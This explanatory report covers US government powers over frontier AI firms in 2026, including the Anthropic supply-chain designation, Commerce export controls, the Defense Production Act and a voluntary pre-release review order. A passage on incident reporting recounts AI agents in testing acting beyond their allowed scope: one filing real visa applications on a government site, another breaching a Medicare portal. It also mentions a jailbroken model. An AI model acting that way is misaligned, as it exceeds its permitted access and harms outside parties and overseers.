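# Legal and Coercive Powers of Governments over Their Own Frontier AI Firms

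## What a government needs before it can coerce an AI firm

A frontier AI firm trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most are private companies in the United States, with their own views on who should use their models and for what. To force a firm to hand over a model or stop a release, a US official needs a law that allows the order, usually has to give reasons in writing first, and may then have to defend both the legal basis and the reasons in court.

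In 2026 the US government used several of its powers against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The first dispute was over a contract, because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the President give defence orders priority. He then chose to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier could endanger government systems, and it excludes the supplier from covered contracts. A second dispute, in June, was about the security of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

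- 24 February: Hegseth threatens Anthropic with the DPA and with a designation.
- 27 February: President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation.
- 4 March: Anthropic receives the formal designation letter, dated 3 March.
- 9 March: Anthropic sues in a federal court in San Francisco.
- 26 March: The court suspends the February and March measures.
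- 12 June: The Commerce Department sends Anthropic an export-control letter covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 26 June: Commerce exempts some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5.
- 30 June: Commerce withdraws the controls on both models.
- 27 August: The San Francisco court gives final judgment, mostly for Anthropic.
- 25 September: An appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel exclusion under a different statute.
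- 13 October: Anthropic asks that appeals court to rehear the case.

### What a frontier firm has that a government can reach

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture can run the model. A government can order a firm to deliver its weights, forbid it to send them abroad, or try to take them. A firm that delivers its weights may lose control of them. In the August 2026 judgment in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal.), the undisputed evidence was that once a model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down, or see what the Pentagon asks it to do.

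Most customers never receive a model's weights. The firm runs the model on its own servers and sells access over the internet, through an app or a programming interface. An order can stop those sales quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June the company received the Commerce letter ordering it to cut off foreign nationals. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

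The same letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". A firm may therefore need a licence to let its foreign researchers work on its own product. Commerce lifted that requirement for these employees on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. Just Security noted that a presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter listed ways agencies might help willing AI companies, including with personnel vetting.

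Frontier firms rent much of their computing power. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, pointed out that Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's cloud infrastructure and are also major Pentagon contractors. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, it would have cut the company off from that infrastructure.

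A government with no direct power over an AI firm may have power over its landlords or lenders. PitchBook (2026), an investment-research firm, examined Anthropic's deal to rent computing power from SpaceX's xAI division, a direct competitor. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, and PitchBook estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, traces more of these arrangements through other companies' filings, including a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky and a financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt that leases Google's chips to Anthropic.

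The government is also a customer, though its own spending is the smaller part of the revenue at risk. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", largely because other companies that sell to the Pentagon would drop Claude.

### Legal authority and written findings

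Federal law forbids an agency from imposing a sanction or issuing an order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". The President is under a similar limit. Since the steel seizure case of 1952, courts have asked whether an act of Congress or the Constitution authorizes a presidential order.

A government's power to coerce a firm usually comes from a statute. Congress gives a named official a power for a stated purpose, and the official can do only what the text allows. Regulations made under the statute can supply the detail. Commerce's June letter cited both the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the department's rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country or reach foreigners.

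A contract term, by contrast, binds the firm only because the firm signed it. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused, which started the dispute. Constitutional power, such as the President's command of the armed forces, rarely authorizes an order to a private company without a statute.

Trump's instruction of 27 February, a social media post that named no statute, shows what happens when a government acts without a legal basis. The Northern District of California held that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, broke the rule that agency orders must be authorised when they cut Anthropic off. But the court rejected Anthropic's broader claim that the President had breached the separation of powers, partly because exceeding a statute is not in itself a constitutional violation. A firm may therefore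 have more success challenging the agencies that carry out an order than the President who gave it.

Congress wrote most of the relevant statutes for purposes other than regulating AI. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed the candidates in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* and found the DPA and the EAR among the most promising. They gave similar weight to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President block or regulate dealings with a foreign interest after declaring an emergency. They also judged that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. Officials who want to act sooner have to apply existing statutes to frontier AI. The Supreme Court has made that harder by ending deference to agencies' readings of statutes (*Loper Bright*, 2024) and by requiring clear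 authority from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance (the major questions doctrine).

Most of these powers also require a finding, generally in writing. To use the DPA's priority powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them, the President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The President must also find that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. Section 3252 of Title 10, the statute behind the March designation letter in the San Francisco case, asks for more steps:

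- The Secretary consults procurement or other relevant officials.
- The Secretary determines in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
- The Secretary notifies the relevant committees of Congress.

Section 4713 of Title 41, which the Pentagon used in parallel, requires the same two determinations. It also entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the decision. The head of an agency may delay that notice after finding that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, as the D.C. Circuit explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

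Having to make such findings slows officials a little and gives judges something to check. In the San Francisco case, the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. A government needs no comparable finding to stop buying from a firm. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out early that if the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could decline to renew the contract and go to a competitor.

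### How a challenge moves through the courts

A firm that objects to an order normally sues in a federal district court. Its quickest remedy is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days, sometimes within hours, and which usually keeps things as they are for a couple of weeks. The firm can then seek a preliminary injunction, which suspends the government's action while the court decides the case. To get one, the firm must show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not later repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Anthropic got its preliminary injunction 17 days after filing.

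Appealing an injunction does not pause it. The government also needs a stay pending appeal, an order that suspends the injunction until the higher court rules. When Rita Lin, the San Francisco judge, granted the injunction in March, she gave the government a week to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). The government appealed without seeking an emergency stay. In August it asked Lin to pause her final order for seven days. She refused because the government had complied with the earlier injunction for five months and could point to no resulting harm.

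Final judgment settles the case in the trial court. If nobody disputes the facts that matter, the judge can decide the case from the written filings, which is called summary judgment. If the firm wins, the court may cancel the order and permanently forbid officials to carry it out, or it may grant less. The D.C. Circuit has sometimes sent a designation with procedural errors back to the agency for repair and left it in force in the meantime. Lin declined to do that for Anthropic because she found substantive errors as well as procedural ones. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) explains that her judgment then opened a 60-day window for a new appeal.

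Some statutes change where and how quickly a company must sue. A supplier that wants to fight an exclusion under section 4713 must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice, and no other court may hear the challenge. Anthropic's dispute therefore became two cases. The D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic a stay in April, so the section 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout the months when Lin's injunction blocked the section 3252 designation. Someone other than the target of an order may also sue. The challenge to the June export letter that Mayer Brown reported came from an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada.

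A firm that sues to cancel an agency's order cannot win damages in that suit. To seek compensation, it has to bring a separate claim, usually in the Court of Federal Claims, that the government broke a contract or took its property. A property claim rests on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A compensation claim can take years and may fail, and it does not stop the order.

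### Speed and survival

Strong powers differ from weak ones in how quickly an official's decision affects the firm and whether the order would survive a challenge.

Speed is best measured by the time until the firm's first real loss, which can come much sooner than full compliance. The June letter took effect the same evening. After Trump's post in February, most of the eight civilian agencies whose orders Lin later held unlawful acted within hours, while the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A threat can also set a short deadline, as when Hegseth gave Anthropic on 24 February until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept his terms.

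Whether a coercive measure will survive in court is much harder to predict, because the outcome can depend on the statute, the record and the judges. Lin found no basis for the section 3252 designation; 29 days later the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the section 4713 exclusion, which arose from the same dispute. The appeals panel split two to one, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

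A government order can have much of its effect on a firm before a court overturns it, because a court that cancels a designation cannot make customers return. Before the March injunction, companies that sell to the government had begun to reassess their use of Claude, and many were looking to drop it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts.

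The injunction did not require the Pentagon to resume using Anthropic's models, since it left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. In mid-June the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off those models (Fortune, 2026). MeriTalk found that the removal was still going on at the end of July. Even after Lin's judgment, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. His claim had some basis, because the section 4713 exclusion was still in force.

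A government that can impose controls quickly can also offer to lift them in return for commitments from the firm. Anthropic disagreed with the June letter but obeyed it, and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue for its withdrawal. By the time Commerce partly eased the controls on 26 June, Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce dropped the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic made further security commitments, which DW reported. The government obtained these commitments within 18 days, without first having to win in court on whether Commerce could control the models this way.

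The February measures were just as fast but gained the Pentagon less. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, but Anthropic sued five days later. The government later argued that the company had suffered little, because it still spoke freely, had risen in value and had kept its federal contracts. Lin attributed the limited harm to the injunction she had issued.

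## Making a firm report on its models and open them before release

A government needs to know what a model can do before it can decide whether to restrict it, and the firm that trained the model usually knows far more than any agency. In 2023 the Biden administration used an information-gathering power in the DPA to order firms to report on their models. The Trump administration revoked that order, then in June 2026 invited firms to show the government their models before release. One of its officials has since described what may happen to firms that do not cooperate.

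### The information power in the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the DPA, in Title VII, lets the President demand information from "any person", including companies. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the President to require reports, make a firm keep records, inspect its books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The President can do this by subpoena, regulation or questionnaire. The President can also delegate the work, and the Commerce Department did it for AI. The DPA power to make a firm supply goods or services is separate and has stricter conditions.

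Section 705 applies even without an emergency or a shortage. The information need only be "necessary or appropriate", in the President's discretion, to carry out the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. There are two procedural limits. Someone with authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no agency already has adequate data.

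If a firm asks for confidential treatment of what it hands over, officials may not publish or disclose the information unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks that rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The same maximum penalties apply to anyone who wilfully refuses to answer.

A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, although the prison term might worry its executives. Contempt of court is the more serious threat. If a firm ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish the firm if it disobeys the order. The firm can raise its legal objections in court before handing anything over. If a firm is determined to resist, section 705 is therefore slower than an export-control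 letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

The right to inspect "property" might extend to testing a model on the firm's own servers. The Biden administration instead asked firms for the results of their own tests. Section 705 expires unless Congress keeps extending it, though its text provides for two more years of information-gathering after the Act ends.

### The reporting duty of 2023

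President Biden applied section 705 to AI in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order required Commerce to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could be good at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as designing biological weapons or finding ways into computer systems.

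Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the order used computing power as the test. A firm had to report a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. Model developers had to tell Commerce about:

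- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were secured;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the DPA to compel such reports. In September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, a firm would have to tell the bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the firm would have 30 days to answer. Commerce expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

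The rule never became final. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. Section 705 did not change, so another president could issue a similar order.

Republican members of Congress and free-market groups had objected that Biden was stretching a defence production law to regulate AI without Congress's agreement. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the DPA, but red-team results concern a product's safety and have little obvious connection with whether American factories and software firms can supply the military. Critics could also point to the quarterly schedule, which looked more like supervision than an industrial survey. A reporting duty can also become a de facto safety standard, because a firm that must file its test results will want them to be good.

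The statute's wording supported the rule's defenders. It expressly mentions reports and record-keeping, which suggests a continuing duty, and Commerce had long used the statute to survey industries that supply the military. The DPA's definition of national defence also covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Commerce argued that the government needed to know whether models it might rely on for defence were safe and reliable. Neither the order nor the proposed rule let Commerce delay or forbid a model.

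Before the revocation, no court ruled on whether the statute authorized the reporting duties. The duties to report computing clusters and the security of model weights fit the statute's language about industrial capacity fairly well. The duty to report red-team results was more open to legal challenge, particularly since judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of the statute it administers.

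### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order does not invoke section 705 or any other specific source of power over AI firms. Its instructions on frontier models are all to officials, and it places no duty on the firms.

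Officials at the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A firm could tell whether it had to report under Biden's order by counting its own training operations, but under Trump's order it has to ask the government. Because the tests measure only cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not qualify.

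The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A participating firm can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the firm can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the firm and the government choose together. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, had a 90-day window.

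The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a review before the later public release. The order puts no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days after the government first sees it.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement through the order anyway, because the order relies on no statute that would allow it. It predicted that any attempt would quickly fail in court.

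The disclaimer gives firms little protection, however. It covers only the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including Commerce's power over exports. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a firm that believed officials were treating the framework as compulsory could not sue under section 3(c). It would have to wait until an agency acted against it and then challenge that action.

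### An unpublished framework

The government began to influence releases before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI as saying it had limited the launch at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

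Government officials had to approve the first users of GPT-5.6 one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If so, the government went beyond the role described in the executive order, which is to help a firm select trusted partners.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete. Constantin (2026) reported that day, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to go over the framework. They were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, which left some doubt about how final the text was.

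At that meeting Trump's advisers told the companies that the testing would not, for now, extend to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large exemption, because a check before release matters more for these models than for closed ones. Anthropic could switch its models off in June, but nobody can recall an open model's weights once they are on other people's computers.

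Secrecy also favours the companies that previewed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Five Democratic senators had already written to ask what standards officials were using to assess models.

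The number of participating firms is unclear. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating firm may also share its models with foreign governments.

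Later news has been more about the testing than the wording of the order. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page, describes a mid-November White House meeting at which officials discussed testing models before release under the June order. According to the post, the NSA and a Commerce Department centre carry out the tests.

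### Incident reports and the threat of export controls

A review before release cannot catch everything, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while firms were still testing their models. An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the government about this itself. OpenAI was slower to report a more serious incident. After one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox.

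*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no federal law clearly requires a firm to report such incidents. California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours once they take effect at the start of 2027. But the states define a critical incident narrowly, and Fischer and Presta found that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment had clearly met the definition.

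The White House has relied on pledges and warnings. In late September, Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump called "morally binding". The following month, his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official from the Anthropic contract dispute, in charge of building an incident-reporting system for firms. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October.

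In an interview with The Information the next day, Michael described the alternative to cooperation. He agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He gave Anthropic as an example. By his account, the government found that someone had jailbroken (bypassed the safety restrictions of) one of the company's models, Anthropic refused to pull the model back, and the company was under export controls within two hours. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as concluding that people could count on the administration "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

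Such a statement makes a voluntary request harder to refuse, but it carries a legal risk for the government. Export controls are meant to address the danger of technology reaching foreigners. If Commerce used them against a firm that had merely declined to cooperate, the firm could cite Michael's words as evidence that the official reason was a pretext.

The administration has since softened its approach. According to Emergent, the task force used its November meeting to urge agencies to limit, for at least the next 12 months, the liability of companies that report critical incidents. On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance saying it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, though it would still prosecute crimes. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reported that companies should be ready to explain their controls to prosecutors. Neither the task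 force's recommendation nor the guidance makes reporting compulsory.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system makes firms get permission before they act and penalises those that go ahead without it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for frontier models. It concedes that no single step created this system and bases its case on the sequence of events. Ten days after the order promised voluntary review, Commerce forced two models off the market. OpenAI then held back its own launch when the government asked. The group argues that, after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional.

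Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the right, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. The paper takes the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof that Trump's order works as an involuntary preapproval system, as its author had predicted when Trump signed it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described the arrangement to Yicai as a "soft compliance" system. She thinks a firm cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

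The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. But it objects that Trump has taken such a power without a statute and exercises it in secret. An administration could then, for example, delay one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own. The group offers no evidence that this has happened.

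On the other side, the order's text is clear, and the law firm Latham & Watkins advised that the framework is "expressly voluntary" and not a licensing regime. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The Anthropic episode is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Commerce acted under export law and, if Michael's account is right, in response to a particular security problem. Anthropic cannot have been punished for staying out of a framework that officials had not yet written. OpenAI's delay lasted only about two weeks. The framework also exempts every model whose weights the public can download, which a licensing system probably would not do.

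The sceptics are right that a firm would not violate Executive Order 14409 by releasing a covered model without showing it to anyone. Its lawyers would still have to warn it about the June controls and about Michael's readiness to use the same power again. The best evidence that participation is voluntary in practice would be a firm that declined to take part, released its model and faced no consequences. Because the government discloses neither the participants nor the threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether any firm has tried this.

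Informality also makes the system harder to challenge. When an agency refuses a licence, the applicant can normally challenge the decision in court. A firm that delays a launch at an official's request has no refusal to appeal. It might argue that the pressure violated its First Amendment rights, but it would have to be willing to sue the officials who will see its next model.

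## Making a firm supply its technology: the Defense Production Act

A government that learns from reports and tests what a firm has built may still have no right to use it. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened Anthropic, telling its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the DPA would let him compel the company to provide Claude on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concluded from press reports that Hegseth probably meant Title I, which contains the Act's main powers of compulsion. Biden had based his reporting requirement on Title VII.

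Hegseth never issued a DPA order, so no court has ruled on what Title I would have let him demand.

### Priority, compelled acceptance and allocation

Section 101 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4511) lets the President give defence orders priority. A firm that receives one of these "rated" orders must fill it before its ordinary commercial orders. For a frontier firm, this means that it must give the government access to its programming interface before other customers, but the product is the same. The Pentagon already rates many routine purchases, including software and IT services, and Rozenshtein regards this use of the power as well established.

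The same section lets the President make a firm accept an order it would rather decline, if the President finds the firm capable of performing it. A firm may therefore have to supply the Pentagon even if it does not want the Pentagon as a customer.

The President can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defence. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. In the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used the Act to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has found that the government has otherwise barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Rozenshtein quotes him comparing the power's broad wording to the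 sort that government lawyers slip into bills "when no one is watching".

The President rarely has to sign anything, because Executive Order 13603 (2012) delegates most of Title I to cabinet departments. Commerce, which covers most industrial goods and services, lets the Pentagon place rated orders for its own programmes. Once the Secretary of Defense has determined in writing that a programme is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, an authorized contracting officer can rate individual orders for it. Most rated orders carry the code DO. DX orders take priority over them, and only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can give a programme DX status.

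Title I requires the findings about scarcity and civilian disruption only when the government wants "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", although the Congressional Research Service treats them as a condition for using Title I at all. The government would probably not need the findings for an order for one firm's model for the Pentagon's own use, but it might need them for an order limiting how much of the model the public could buy.

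Commerce's regulations restrict allocation more than the statute does. The department's stated policy is to allocate only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply, or when relying on them would cause severe and prolonged economic disruption. It also promises to spread allocation orders fairly among suppliers. An allocation order against a single AI firm, when its competitors were willing to sell, would be hard to reconcile with that policy. Commerce could amend its regulations, but that would take time and draw attention to why it wanted the change.

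Under Title I, the government has to pay for what it orders from a firm, and the firm can charge its usual price. Title I does not let the government take the firm's property without buying it. The Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

### Accepting or refusing a rated order

Under Section 700.13 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a firm has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO rated order and 10 for a DX rated order, and it must give reasons for a rejection. If officials place the order for emergency preparedness and need faster action, they can shorten the deadline to as little as 12 hours for an imminent hazard or six hours for one that has already occurred.

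A firm must reject a delivery date that it cannot meet, but it then has to offer the earliest date it can. It cannot give its ordinary customers' orders as the reason for a delay, since the purpose of a rating is to move those orders back. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a firm that treats its customers alike may also refuse an order when:

- the buyer will not meet the firm's regularly established terms of sale or payment;
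- the firm does not supply the item or perform the service;
- the firm makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

These grounds could matter a great deal to an AI firm. The rule on items for a firm's own use, for example, might protect a model that the firm runs only for its own researchers. But all three grounds apply "unless Commerce directs otherwise," so Commerce can override them. If it did, the firm would have to argue that the statute itself did not authorize the order.

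Wilful refusal carries the same maximum fine and prison term as defying a section 705 demand, and here too a firm that disobeys a court order risks contempt. Rozenshtein cites Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the 2024 review of existing powers over AI. Bullock expected a firm to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order.

### Displaced customers and informal pressure

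A firm that puts a government order ahead of others may breach its contracts with other customers. Section 707 of the DPA protects it from liability for damages that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A firm that doubts an order's legality is therefore safer obeying it than refusing. However, a foreign court hearing a foreign customer's claim might not apply an American statute.

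The protection can also cover a firm that complies before it receives a formal order. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the airline sued over jets delivered late during the Vietnam War. The manufacturer blamed the government, which had pressed its suppliers, often informally, to put military work first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. The Fifth Circuit reversed and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly kept the jury from treating informal government pressure as an excuse for the delays. The appeals court reasoned that officials had long relied on voluntary cooperation, with the formal power in reserve, and that a supplier should not have to insist on a written order to be protected.

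*Eastern* makes informal pressure more effective, because a firm that gives in has a defence against customers whose contracts it fails to meet. The case did not test whether a firm could refuse such pressure, because the manufacturer had complied. It is also of little help if the government asks for something that Title I could not compel, because no reserve power then justifies the pressure.

The Supreme Court identified another limit of section 707 in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), holding that it gives a supplier a defence but does not promise that the government will cover its losses. Two manufacturers of Agent Orange had sought reimbursement for what they paid to settle claims by Vietnam veterans. An AI firm would likewise have to bear the loss if customers left because it had put government orders ahead of theirs.

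### A rated order, day by day

Suppose an invented firm, Northgate, runs 400,000 AI chips. It uses 200,000 to serve paying customers and 160,000 for training and research, and it keeps 40,000 free for busy periods. The Pentagon orders a year's access to Northgate's existing model at the usual price and wants 60,000 chips, or 15% of the firm's computing capacity, dedicated to its own use.

- Day 1, Monday: The order arrives with a DO rating and a start date four weeks away.
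- Day 2, Tuesday: Northgate asks Commerce for an exception, which does not suspend the order. It also sues and requests a temporary restraining order.
- Day 4, Thursday: A judge who has given the government a day or two to reply could halt the order. In an extreme case a judge might do so on Day 2.
- Day 19, Friday: A judge as quick as Lin, who took 17 days in Anthropic's case, could grant a preliminary injunction.
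- Day 22, Monday: The 15 working days end, and Northgate must have accepted or rejected the order.
- Day 29, Monday: The Pentagon's access begins.

On this timetable, a court could rule before Northgate lost any capacity. A DX rating would move the deadline for an answer up to Day 15, but a temporary restraining order might still come well before then. An emergency-preparedness order could require an answer on the first evening and delivery soon afterwards. Unless a judge intervened that day, customers would be affected before any court acted.

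The number of customers who lose service depends on where Northgate finds the chips. If it took all 60,000 from customers, it would lose 30% of its revenue-earning capacity. It could instead use the 40,000 free chips and pause research on another 20,000, and customers would then notice a difference only at busy times. The regulations require a firm to rearrange its work only as much as it needs to meet the delivery date.

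Northgate might also shift the shortage to its supplier's customers. A firm that needs supplies to fill a rated order must use the same rating when it buys them. If Northgate rents its chips from a cloud company, it could send that company a rated order for 60,000 more. The displaced customers might then be hospitals or banks that have never bought anything from Northgate.

A judge could halt the order on Day 4 but probably would not. Northgate would be selling its normal product at its normal price, with protection from its customers' claims for damages. It would have to show harm that money could not repair, such as a lasting loss of customers, and the statute's plain wording on priority would still count against it. Its chances would improve if the Pentagon demanded something that Northgate did not normally sell.

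### What Hegseth could have demanded

Hegseth's threat left open what a DPA order would require. Faster access to Claude would have been the easiest demand to defend, because Claude was an existing product and nobody seriously disputed that the government could put its own orders first. But the Pentagon already had access to Claude and was not complaining about delays. A priority order on the existing terms would have kept the restrictions that Hegseth wanted to remove.

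#### The same model without the contract limits

The Pentagon objected to the terms of use in its contract. Rozenshtein thought it would most likely demand the same model without those terms. The government could argue that this left the product unchanged, since Claude would have the same weights and capabilities. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the President set conditions.

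Anthropic would probably have replied that the restrictions were part of the service, that it sold Claude to no one without them, and that the Pentagon was therefore asking for a new product. The regulations partly support this argument, because a firm can refuse a buyer who rejects its regularly established terms, unless Commerce overrides the refusal. Federal law also bars suppliers from imposing worse terms on rated orders than on comparable ordinary ones. Anthropic did not break this rule if it applied the same restrictions to every customer.

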